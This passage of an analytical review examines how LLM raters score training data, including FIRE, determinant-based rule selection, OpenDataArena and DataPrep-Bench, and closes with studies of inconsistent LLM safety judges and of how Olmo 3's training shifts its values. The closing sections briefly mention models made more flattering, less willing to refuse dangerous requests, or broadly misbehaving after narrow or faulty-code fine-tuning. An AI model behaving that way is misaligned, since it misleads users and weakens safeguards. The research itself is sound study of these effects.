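where reliability is the win rate of the rater's top interval. Independence depends on the rater's correlations with the others. For each pair with correlation r, FIRE calculates a value that falls from 0.5 when r = 0 to 0 when r is 1 or −1. The simplest version Xu and colleagues tried is (1 − |r|)/2. The version they adopted is 1.5 − |r| − 2^(−r²), which gives 0.26 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.03 at 0.9.

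If raters A and B correlate at 0.9, and each correlates with rater C at 0.3, the pair values add up to an independence of 0.03 + 0.26 = 0.29 each for A and B, and 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52 for C. Rater C then counts 1.8 times as much as A, and nearly as much as A and B together. In a plain average, the near-duplicates A and B would together count twice as much as C.

FIRE then repeats the calculation 50 times, so a rater gains more from being independent of raters that are also independent. In this example, the repetition undoes much of the discount. Rater C ends up with about 1.36 times the weight of A, but A and B together still outweigh it by roughly 1.5 to 1, so the final formula reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it.

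Xu and colleagues tested FIRE by pretraining a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight tasks was 47.5 with random data, 48.1 with the best single rater and 50.0 with all four raters combined by FIRE. A version that recalculates the correlations as it narrows the data reached 50.4, the paper's headline gain of 2.9 points over random data. Selecting data by a plain average of the four normalised scores gave only 47.1, lower than any rater used alone, much as in Meta-rater. With 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, accuracy was 55.7 with FIRE and 54.1 with random data.

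Removing the common scale from FIRE lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the discount for overlap and 0.2 for the reliability weights. The common scale makes the four raters' scores comparable, but it also adds thousands of new judgments from GPT-4o about which texts are useful for pretraining. GPT-4o therefore acts as a fifth rater that affects all four scores, and some of FIRE's advantage over the plain average may come from its judgments.

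Xu and colleagues also note that the combined rating correlates strongly with each of the four original ratings, and take this as confirmation that FIRE consolidates them. But a sum always correlates with its parts, and even four unrelated scores of equal weight would each correlate with their sum at 0.5.

### Choosing rules with a determinant

The third method leaves out overlapping raters. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 rules for judging texts for a given task, such as medicine or coding, and checked them by hand. Llama-3-8B scored 10,000 texts from 0 to 1 on each rule, giving each rule a vector of 10,000 scores. A program then chose 10 of the 50 rules, and the average of a text's scores on those 10 determined how likely it was to enter the training set.

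There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 rules from 50, too many to check them all. The program instead draws a set at random using a determinantal point process (DPP), which favours sets of dissimilar rules. It first builds a table of similarities between rules. The probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table covering that set.

For two rules whose vectors have an average of zero and a length of 1, the similarity is their correlation r, and the determinant is

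1 × 1 − r × r = 1 − r²

For two rules with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², which is the squared area of the parallelogram their vectors span and falls to zero as the vectors align. It is 0.19 for a pair with a correlation of 0.9 and 0.91 for a pair with a correlation of 0.3, so the second pair is almost five times as likely to be drawn. The effect is stronger in larger sets. For three rules, the determinant is 0.028 if every pair correlates at 0.9 and 0.784 if every pair correlates at 0.3, a ratio of 28.

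Li and colleagues apply the determinant to the raw scores, without subtracting the average or scaling the vectors to the same length. If two uncorrelated rules both have an average score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, their vectors therefore point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The procedure still favours lower correlations when rules have the same average and spread, but it also favours rules with high or widely spread scores. If one of the two rules had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead, the determinant would be 65% larger, though the correlation would still be zero.

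For each task, the team drew 20,000 texts from a random sample of one million SlimPajama texts and used them to train a model. They trained Pythia-1B for film reviews and medicine, and Llama-3-8B for mathematics and code. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | Before training | Random texts | One overall score | QuRating's four criteria | Ten chosen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 44.5 | 43.9 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 53.5 |
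| Medicine | 26.2 | 28.9 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| Code | 45.4 | 38.7 | 45.9 | 43.1 | 48.6 |

The ten rules gave the best results on all four tasks, beating a single overall score from the same rater by 1.9 to 2.7 points. They also beat ten rules chosen at random and the average of all 50, which suggests that the choice of rules mattered.

Some of these scores are close to chance, though. The film-review dataset has two labels, positive and negative, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the best model scored 53.5%. The medical questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model trained with the ten rules scored 24.6% and 26.8% on two of the three medical tests. The results for mathematics and code are more convincing because they are not as close to chance.

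### What better performance proves

Choosing rules by a determinant favors any score that differs from the others, even if it differs because it is wrong. A rule that scored texts at random would be almost uncorrelated with the others, so the procedure would favor it over most real rules. Noise that widens the spread of the raw scores would make a rule even more likely to be chosen. FIRE has the same weakness because its independence weight is highest for a rater that agrees with none of the others, and only the reliability weight limits that rater's influence.

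A determinant of 0.91 may therefore come from two rules that measure different constructs, or from two that measure the same construct so unreliably that only 30% of the variance in each score reflects it.

Combining such scores could still improve the selection. If k scores each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at c, their average has an error variance of (1 + (k − 1)c)/k. For ten scores, this is 0.10 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.55 if they correlate at 0.5. Ten weakly correlated rules may therefore give a more accurate average than ten strongly correlated ones, even if all the rules measure a single general quality.

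Li and colleagues' comparison with human ratings fits this account. Five annotators rated the overall quality of 300 examples from each of four task datasets. Sets of rules that correlated less with each other tended to have average scores closer to the human ratings, which is evidence that the procedure does not mostly select noise. But the annotators gave each example only one overall rating, so the comparison can't show whether a rule about clarity, for example, measured clarity.

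Training gains also vary between experiments. Three teams pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter models on SlimPajama texts chosen by QuRating's raters and compared each model with one pretrained on randomly selected texts.

| Gain over random, in points | Wettig and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Facts and trivia | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
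| Required expertise | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Writing style | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

The raters were the same, so the differences must come from the test tasks, the amount of data, the sampling method or chance. Depending on the study, writing style is either worthless or nearly as good as the best criterion. If the benefit of one score varies this much between studies, a gain of a point or two from combining scores can't establish what the scores measure.

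Results on separate kinds of task are more informative than averages, and they show that quality scores can't all be measuring only one thing. When Wettig and colleagues kept only the texts that scored highest for required expertise, accuracy rose by 1.9 points on reading comprehension and fell by 6.3 on commonsense reasoning. Keeping the texts with the highest educational value raised reading comprehension by 3.8 points and left commonsense reasoning almost unchanged (−0.1). In DataMan, models trained on creative and on professional texts had similar averages, but the creative model scored 60.6 on commonsense tasks and the professional model 54.8.

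Xu and colleagues ran a check that comes closer to Campbell and Fiske's requirements. They took 1,000 texts from the top selections of each QuRating rater and had GPT-4o answer yes or no on every criterion. The column headings in the published results seem to be in the wrong order. As printed, only 47.1% of the texts chosen for educational value count as educational, compared with 97.1% of those chosen for required expertise. If the columns instead follow the order of the questions in the paper's appendix, the results make much better sense:

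| Texts chosen for | Polished style | Many facts | Educational | Needs expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 94.0% | 53.5% | 62.9% | 25.6% |
| Facts and trivia | 46.0% | 97.3% | 88.7% | 42.2% |
| Educational value | 50.8% | 76.3% | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| Required expertise | 39.0% | 85.8% | 93.8% | 97.1% |

On this reading, texts chosen by each rater do better on that rater's criterion than texts chosen by the other three. Writing style and required expertise are clearly distinct. Educational value is much less so, since texts chosen for expertise or facts are nearly as likely to count as educational as those chosen for educational value. Because GPT-4o is a different model from the GPT-3.5 that supplied the original judgments, this check is stronger than correlations within one rater, although the two models may share some biases.

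Even a distinct and useful score can measure something other than its name suggests. Educational value gave the best average results in QuRating's experiments, but Wettig and colleagues found that some pages that scored highly on it are about schools and universities and don't teach anything.

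## Which scores predict a fine-tuned model's performance: OpenDataArena and DataPrep-Bench

How well a score predicts a later result, which psychologists call its predictive validity, can help show whether an unusual score captures a separate property or just noise. Two scores that measure the same property equally well should predict the same results. Random error doesn't predict anything, so if one score predicts success in mathematics and another predicts success in coding, they differ by more than random error.

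*Less is More* (2026) used several metrics to select training data from a pool of 5,000 examples for models that summarise scientific papers. Selecting by AlignScore, which checks a summary against its source, produced the model with the highest AlignScore, and selecting by G-Eval, an LLM judge, produced the model with the highest G-Eval score. The test is partly circular because it used these two metrics both to select data and to evaluate the resulting models. But the AlignScore selection also did best on FineSurE, a third metric that was not used for selection.

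### OpenDataArena's datasets and scorers

*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compares over 120 public fine-tuning datasets. The team fine-tuned base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on 22 benchmarks of general ability, mathematics, code and reasoning. It also scored each dataset on more than a dozen properties and calculated rank correlations between these scores and the models' benchmark results. Some scores describe only the prompts, and others the prompts and responses together.

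Three of the scorers are common in research on data selection. Deita complexity estimates how demanding a prompt is. Its developers had a language model rewrite prompts into harder and harder versions, then trained a scorer on the results to rate new prompts from 1 to 6. Deita quality rates the response, and the OpenDataArena team describes it as covering overall quality, helpfulness and correctness, so it can't separate those constructs. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares how well a model predicts the response with and without the prompt:

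IFD = average loss on the response given the prompt / average loss on the response alone

If the loss per token is 0.9 with the prompt and 1.2 without it, IFD is 0.75. A value near 1 means the prompt hardly helped, which selection methods treat as a sign of difficulty. In a long response, the model predicts later tokens mostly from earlier ones, so IFD probably rises with length.

### Response length in mathematics and code

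Response length was the strongest positive predictor of performance, with a correlation of 0.40 overall and 0.81 in mathematics, but −0.29 in code. An LLM judge's ratings of response correctness and completeness also correlated positively with performance, but its ratings of prompts did not. Prompt clarity had a correlation of −0.51 with results in mathematics, and prompt complexity had almost no predictive value.

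"Thinking probability", a trained model's estimate of how likely a prompt is to need multi-step reasoning, also changed sign, correlating at 0.54 with results in code and −0.69 in mathematics. If two scores correlate at a and b with the same outcome, their correlation with each other must lie within ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). For response length and thinking probability in mathematics, that range is −0.98 to −0.13. Datasets with longer responses therefore tended to have prompts scored as less likely to need multi-step reasoning, which is odd if both scores reflect how much reasoning a problem takes.

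The datasets' topics could produce these reversals. If coding prompts get high thinking probabilities and math prompts get low ones, a high score will predict good results in code and poor results in mathematics, whether or not the score measures the need for reasoning.

Topic may explain the result for length too. The OpenDataArena team concludes that concise responses are better for teaching code. Yet responses in one dataset, OpenThoughts3, average more than 14,000 tokens, far longer than those in other datasets. The team's follow-up paper, *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that training on this dataset raised Qwen2.5's coding average from 50.1 to 67.0. It also reports results for two datasets with responses from the same reasoning model, AM-Thinking-v1. The code dataset raised the coding average to 68.7, while the mathematics dataset lowered it to 39.5.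 The negative correlation with length may therefore arise because many datasets with long responses are about mathematics.

In mathematics, response length is confounded with the training recipe. The team meant to keep all settings constant, but it used a separate recipe for datasets with long chains of reasoning. For Qwen2.5, that recipe had a learning rate ten times as high and a limit of 32,768 tokens per example instead of 4,096. Any benefit from those settings would look like a benefit of long responses.

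Long responses also often come from recent reasoning models, which are much better at mathematics than the models that wrote the responses in older datasets. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, average mathematics results rose from about 35 for datasets released in 2023 to about 56 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the correlation of 0.81 may therefore reflect the skill of the model that wrote the responses rather than their length.

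A judge's preference for long answers is a less likely explanation, because most of these benchmarks have definite answers. It matters more in tests of open-ended chat. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) examined 50 pairs of answers from such a test. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, although the human annotator also found the extra detail helpful.

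### Length as a common cause

Selection experiments within one pool avoid some of these problems. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on training data for reasoning, had a language model answer each candidate question and kept the questions with the longest answers. This was the best filter for mathematics and science, while a difficulty rating was better for code. One model wrote all the measured answers, so differences between writers can't explain the result. But hard questions tend to need long answers, so length may have measured difficulty.

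Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested whether length explains the apparent value of other scores. They sorted examples by one measure at a time, divided them into three bins with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each bin. The ratio of response length to prompt length was the most reliable predictor of low loss on held-out data.

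Similarity in meaning between prompt and response also looked useful in one of the two datasets, Natural Instructions, where 49% of the examples with the highest length ratios were in the bin with the greatest similarity. In the other dataset, FLAN, 49% of such examples were in the middle similarity bin, which performed best. After the researchers removed the examples with high length ratios from FLAN, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the examples with high similarity hardly changed the results for length ratio. At least some of similarity's predictive power therefore came from length.

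The advantage of a high ratio may come simply from more training signal. When bins have equal numbers of tokens, the bin with the highest ratios contains the most response tokens, which supply most of that signal. Necula and colleagues also used one random seed and only the early part of training, and LLM judges' scores for the models' answers overlapped heavily between bins.

A score that isn't named for length can still depend on it. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) measures the richness of a text by counting the distinct features it activates inside a language model. In Alpaca, this count has a 0.92 correlation with length, as one would expect, since a longer text has more chances to activate each feature.

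Other scores favour short responses. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) used methods that estimate each example's influence on the trained model to select the top 10% of a pool of preference pairs. With one method, TracIn, the preferred response was the shorter one in 80.6% of the selected pairs, compared with 39.9% in a random selection. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) examines filters that keep responses to which a model assigns high probability. The selected responses averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones about 15,400. Longer responses were more probable per token, however, and the paper attributes the selection of shorter ones to the length of individual reasoning steps.

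A scorer can also process only part of a long response. According to OpenDataArena's *Model-based Scorers*, a guide to the project's software, one of the project's reward models accepts at most 4,096 tokens by default, and any excess is cut from the beginning. It would score only the last part of a 14,000-token response, without the question.

### Selecting data with five scorers

In their follow-up, Gao and colleagues used five common scorers to select 500,000 examples from the 20 datasets that had performed best in OpenDataArena. The scorers were Deita complexity, Deita quality, a reward model, an LLM judge and IFD. The team made one selection using the plain average of the five scores and another using a weighted average, tuned by experiment, that counted complexity and the reward model twice as much as the other three.

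The team also built a mixture of about the same size from measured results alone. It started with LIMO, the 817-example dataset with the largest gain per example, and added four datasets that ranked near the top in particular domains. It then grouped the examples by meaning and sampled at random within each group. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | General | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning | Average |
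|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.4 | 39.8 | 50.1 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| Plain average of five scorers | 60.8 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 51.9 | 58.1 |
| Tuned weights | 60.2 | 70.4 | 59.4 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| Measured dataset performance | 63.4 | 72.8 | 66.7 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

If the five scorers ranked the examples identically, changing their weights would not change the selection. The tuned weights gained 2.8 points, mostly in mathematics and code, which suggests that the scorers are not fully redundant. But the change in weights was modest: even if the five scores were uncorrelated and equally spread out, the weighted sums before and after tuning would correlate at 0.94, and at 0.99 if each pair of scores correlated at 0.5. The two selections would then share most of their examples, and some of the 2.8 points could come from chance or from tuning the weights to the benchmarks. If the scores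 had very different spreads, the weights could have mattered more.

A run with each scorer alone would show whether the other four add anything, but the comparison includes no such runs.

Selection by measured performance did 4.7 points better than the tuned weights. It had a large advantage, because many of the benchmarks used to identify the best datasets were also in the final test. It also guaranteed data from each domain, whereas a ranking by complexity or reward could select mostly one kind of problem. The gap was largest in code, at 7.3 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 2.4. The scorers may therefore have failed to balance the mixture, which is little evidence about whether they are redundant.

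Gao and colleagues built a smaller mixture of about 100,000 examples from LIMO and two leading datasets for mathematics and code, choosing the longest examples within each group. This mixture scored 61.0, about the same as the tuned weights achieved with five times as much data, which makes the five scorers look less impressive.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, scores meant to find demanding questions led to models that performed very differently. Gao and colleagues selected 100,000 questions by each of several methods and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. The average over four tests was 37.2 with random questions, 39.2 with the highest Deita complexity, and 24.0 with the highest thinking probability. It was 44.7 when they gave priority to questions that Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, had failed in all four attempts. Two of the tests are competition papers of 30 questions, so small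 gaps mean little, but thinking probability also came last and repeated failure first on the two larger tests. All the candidate questions were mathematical, so differences between mathematics and code can't explain why thinking probability did so badly.

### Ratings of correctness

Correctness correlates positively with performance across datasets, but this relationship also needs to be tested within a single pool. Gao and colleagues did this using a checker that compares each response's final answer with a reference answer. Training on 100,000 verified responses gave an average of 77.0 on four mathematics tests, compared with 75.0 for unverified ones.

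An LLM's ratings of correctness were less useful in a study of much smaller models. Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, generated labelled news and social-media texts in four African languages. Five methods, including one in the style of AlpaGasus, each chose 64 examples for training a classifier. The rank correlation between the judged correctness of the chosen labels and the classifier's accuracy, calculated within each combination of language and task, averaged 0.04.

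The correlations behind that average range from strongly negative to 0.90. In three of the eight combinations, nearly all the classifiers had collapsed to the same poor result. In the other five, the correlation averaged 0.50. The study therefore gives a reason to test judged correctness before relying on it, but little evidence that the score is useless.

### DataPrep-Bench and distance from the target domain

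In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (July 2026) tested 18 metrics in six domains. For each domain, they gathered 8 to 14 datasets, some on topic and some not. They fine-tuned three base models on each dataset and correlated each metric's scores with the models' results.

Their own metric compares a candidate dataset with a reference dataset for the domain. An embedding model first converts 5,000 examples from each into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The distance D between the two sets comes from

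D² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

where a and a′ are examples from the candidate, b and b′ are examples from the reference, and k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2). The function k is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If examples are as similar across the two sets as within them, D is close to 0. The metric is −D, so a higher score means a closer match.

The table gives the absolute value of each correlation with performance, averaged over the three base models. Superfiltering is a score based on language-model losses, and required expertise is one of QuRating's criteria.

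| Metric | General | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the domain | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Deita quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Deita complexity | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Required expertise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
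| Superfiltering | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Liang and colleagues found that existing metrics predicted performance in one or two domains and failed in others, where the correlation sometimes had the opposite sign. They describe required expertise as a good predictor in mathematics and science that fails in medicine. Its correlation in medicine had a magnitude of 0.65, so it was presumably negative. Signs could also differ between base models. For Deita quality in law, the three correlations had magnitudes of 0.46, 0.59 and 0.24, which would average 0.43 if the signs matched, but the actual average was 0.04.

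The reward model and Deita quality are both meant to rate a response's overall quality, but the reward model was much more informative in mathematics and Deita quality in medicine. Under Campbell and Fiske's first requirement, two measures of the same construct should agree more closely than this. The pools are small, though, so chance could explain part of the difference.

A close match with the domain predicted performance best in four of the six domains, but topic may again explain much of this. The mathematics pool had three mathematical datasets and seven general ones, such as collections of chat. Labelling each dataset as mathematical or not might have predicted the results nearly as well. The correlation among on-topic datasets alone would be a better test, but three datasets are too few, and medicine, finance and law had only one each.

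The mathematics result has another weakness. Gao and colleagues built its reference dataset, ODA-Math-460k, from questions in 20 existing datasets. One of the largest contributors was ScaleQuest, which is also one of the three mathematical candidates. Liang and colleagues intended to keep the reference separate from the candidates, but some of ScaleQuest's closeness to the reference may come from shared questions.

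Small pools also make the correlations imprecise. With ten datasets, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.97. The study calculated 324 correlations, one for each combination of metric, domain and base model, so about 16 would be significant at the 5% level even if no metric predicted anything.

Response length was not one of the 18 metrics, so the study can't show whether length would have done as well as the reward model in mathematics, or whether the reward model did well there because its scores tracked length.

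### Related datasets and different base models

OpenDataArena has more datasets, but many of them share material. OpenDataArena traced the origins of 70 leading datasets and found 411 datasets connected by 941 links. Thirteen of them reused GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Datasets with common ancestors aren't independent evidence, so the effective sample is smaller than 120. OpenDataArena also found benchmark questions in some training sets, which could raise a model's results for reasons that no quality score measures.

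A dataset's value also depends on the base model. OpenDataArena ranked 23 datasets with Qwen2.5 and again with Qwen3, and the two rankings correlated at 0.90 in mathematics, 0.28 in code and −0.32 in general ability. If the results for two base models correlate at ρ, no single score can correlate with both at more than √((1 + ρ)/2). At −0.32 this limit is 0.58, so even an ideal score would predict general ability poorly for at least one of the two models. With only 23 datasets, the true correlation for general ability could be anywhere from −0.65 to slightly above zero.

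These correlations describe whole datasets and may not hold for single examples within a pool. For example, one dataset may have longer responses than another because a better writer produced it, while the longest responses from a single writer may just be repetitive.

Neither project measures the values or safety of the trained models. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction following and professional subjects, and none of *OpenDataArena*'s scorers rates safety. Training on a dataset could make a model more likely to flatter users, or less likely to refuse a dangerous request, without changing the dataset's rank.

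## Safety ratings, refusals and the values of Olmo 3

A safety filter depends on the rater applying a consistent standard of safety. The Arena-Hard-Auto studies could hardly test this, because most of the models they compared had nearly the same safety score. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) used questions that carry some risk. It took 50 from a safety benchmark's sections on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields, such as whether to grant a loan, and 39 on violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. Adding versions with different names and places brought the first group to 300 questions and the second to 56.

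GPT-4o-mini answered every question, and Google Translate translated each question and answer into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six LLMs then judged each answer yes or no on six criteria, giving all six judgments in one reply. The criteria were refusal, safety, helpfulness, cultural sensitivity, whether the answer explains its decision, and whether it gives enough warnings.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

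α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The correction for chance matters because most answers get the same safety label. If two raters each label a random 95% of answers safe, they will agree on 90.5% of answers, but α will be 0.

In the table, "with itself" compares each rater's verdicts on the six language versions of an answer and gives the median over the raters. "Between raters" compares different raters' verdicts on the English answers.

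| Criterion | Advice, with itself | Advice, between raters | Violence, with itself | Violence, between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Explanation | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Warnings | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Safety | 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The raters agreed most on whether an answer to a violent question was a refusal. The low α values for refusal in the advice set mean little, because GPT-4o-mini almost never refused those questions and so a handful of verdicts determines them. Agreement on the safety of advice was slightly below chance in all six languages.

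### Consistent raters that disagree with each other

Most of the disagreement about advice seems to come from one rater. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give it, while GPT-4o-mini rated all of it safe in every language. Such a difference in strictness alone can push α below zero. For example, if five raters pass every answer and a sixth fails every answer, 10 of the 15 pairs of raters (67%) agree. Chance agreement at those rates is 72%, so α is −0.2.

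The prompt partly supports Haiku's strictness, since it lists advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do harm, among the things that can make a response unsafe. The raters that passed nearly everything arguably followed the prompt less closely than Haiku did. The prompt also lists factual inaccuracy, so this safety score would overlap with a correctness score by design.

The typical rater judged warnings similarly across languages (0.74), but agreement between raters was only 0.13, partly because Command-A was much more likely to rate the warnings sufficient. Each rater apparently applied its own consistent standard for how much warning is enough. Rerunning a rater to check its reliability would not reveal this disagreement, and replacing the rater could change which examples pass. Even perfect consistency isn't reassuring, since GPT-4o-mini achieved it on the safety of advice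 by never failing an answer.

Some verdicts changed with the language alone. One question asked for a loan applicant's likely credit score, and the one-sentence answer gave a range of 700 to 750. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated this answer safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, where its reason was that the answer lacked an explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each advice response in ten ways, and the raters' consistency on explanation fell to a median of 0.27. Some of the changed verdicts are probably correct. One rewrite shortens the response to a sentence or two, which can remove the explanation. Others make the endorsement stronger or more hedged, and in Chen and colleagues' tests that kind of edit can change whether a claim is justified. The study has no systematic human labels, so it can't show which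 changed verdicts were mistakes.

It also measures agreement within each criterion, not correlations between criteria. Some of the criteria can hardly have been separate in the violence set, because most of the answers there were refusals or standard disclaimers, and the prompt defines a complete refusal as unhelpful. The good agreement on helpfulness, and perhaps on safety, may largely be agreement about which answers are refusals.

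### Ranking the values of Olmo 3

Refusals cause a similar problem when researchers measure what training does to a model's values. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the non-profit institute Ai2, which has published the training data, recipes and intermediate versions (Ai2, 2026), so outsiders can test the models before and after each training stage. Sun, Conmy and Engels tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct this way in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. A longer 2026 version, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, adds other models and datasets.

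The Olmo study takes its definition of a value from *Values in the Wild* (2025), which defines one as any normative consideration, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy", that appears to influence an AI's response to a subjective question. That project extracted 3,307 values from conversations with the AI model Claude and sorted them into groups. The Olmo study uses 265 of these groups.

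The test has 43,960 queries, each setting two values against each other without naming them. For each query, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample responses, seven for each value, running from strong opposition (0) to strong support (6). An LLM judge uses these samples to score Olmo's response on both scales, and the value with the higher score wins.

A Bradley-Terry model, with the same formula QuRating used for pairs of texts, finds the scores that best fit the recorded wins. A value that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The 265 values form nearly 35,000 pairs, so each pair is compared little more than once on average, but each value appears in about 330 queries. The relative scores of any two values therefore depend mostly on how each did against other values.

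A single ranking of values may summarize a model poorly. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, whose method the Olmo study follows, used its rankings to predict comparisons that had not been used to fit them. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok-4 and 62.4% for o4-mini, against 50% for guessing. Rankings are also relative, so a value can fall because others rose, even if the model gives it as much weight as before.

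### Safer after fine-tuning, less safe after preference training

The base model, which had only learned to predict text, ranked safety-related values low. Supervised fine-tuning raised them, as expected, since its dataset includes examples written to teach safe behaviour. Preference training then lowered values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age and developmental appropriateness", and raised others such as "luxury", "goal orientation" and "sexual freedom and pleasure". The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. According to the study, this may be because reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program can check.

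*Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning generally set the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and that preference training rarely changed them. The preference data may explain why Olmo 3 differed. A model can learn little about values from a pair whose chosen and rejected responses express similar ones, but Olmo 3's pairs often contain one response that refuses and one that answers.

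### One tendency behind many values

In this test, the response that most strongly expresses a value is often a refusal. For "intellectual property rights", it may be a refusal to reproduce a text. The Olmo study gives each value a refusal score, which is the share of its top-rated sample responses that are refusals. If a value has a refusal score of 0.8 and the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to refuse any query, the value will win about 8 points more often, even if nothing else about the model changes. A general increase in refusals will therefore raise all the values with high refusal scores together.

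The study compared refusal scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models from the test's original publication. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of a model's apparent profile of 265 values may therefore reflect how readily it refuses.

Sun and colleagues drew the same conclusion about Olmo's preference training. They predicted the change in each value from the data alone, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. But most of the change came from Olmo refusing less, and they think their method probably detected only that.

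To reduce the confound, the longer study used new queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse, with sample responses that contained no refusals. The values that had depended most on refusals still tended to move together, though less strongly, so refusals alone do not explain all of the shared movement. The rest could come from a broader tendency towards caution that also affects how a model answers harmless questions, or from a halo effect in the LLM judge, where responses that seem careful overall get similar placements on many values. Human ratings of a sample of the responses would help separate these explanations.

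### Directions for safety and emotion

The method for predicting value changes represents each preference pair and each value as a vector in the model's activation space. A pair's vector is the model's internal activations on the chosen response minus those on the rejected one. The method computes each value's vector in the same way from the test's sample responses. The dot product of a pair's vector and a value's vector estimates how far the pair pushes the model towards that value, and the average over the dataset is the prediction for the value. Predictions were stable even with 1% of a dataset, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over many examples.

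Principal component analysis of the value directions found two main components, one running from safe to non-safe values and the other from emotion to logic. The two components explained less of the variation in the version without refusals. Predictions from only the leading components were sometimes slightly better than predictions from the full vectors, so the finer differences among the 265 values added little and may have been mostly noise.

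This apparent general factor is a property of how the model represents the sample responses, all written by one Claude model. The study's evidence that the directions matter in training comes partly from three narrow datasets on finance, medicine and sport, known to cause broad misbehaviour. The datasets pointed almost the same way in this two-dimensional space despite their different topics, and the models trained on them ended up with similar value rankings.

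Text embeddings predicted the effects of supervised fine-tuning better than activations did, but they failed on a dataset of faulty code that lowered some safety-related values. The embeddings represented its examples only as ordinary programming requests, while Olmo's own activations predicted the effect moderately well. A rater that checks the text of each example for unsafe content might well miss the problem too.

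### Training on half of a dataset

The study also tested selection directly by splitting WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, into a safer and a less safe half according to their predicted effect on values. Supervised fine-tuning on all of WildChat made Olmo safer, and fine-tuning on the safer half alone made it safer still. Training on HH-Helpful, a preference dataset about helpfulness, lowered safety, and training on only its less safe half lowered it further.

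Half of a dataset can have more effect than all of it because its average score can be higher. Suppose the examples' scores along the safe direction are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The safer half then has a mean of 1.0, five times the mean of the whole, because the opposing examples no longer cancel most of the signal. Filtering on any score that correlates with this direction has part of the same effect. Many values lie along this direction, so they will tend to change together.

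The average isn't the whole explanation, though. In the same example, the opposing half has a mean of −0.6 and should push the model clearly the other way, but training on opposing halves produced value changes that were smaller and harder to predict. The study also trained Olmo on a subset of about 16,000 preference pairs, once as labelled and once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The swapped labels raised the values linked to refusal and caused larger changes than the original labels did. Apparently, it was easier to strengthen the fairly safe behaviour Olmo had already learned than to undo it.

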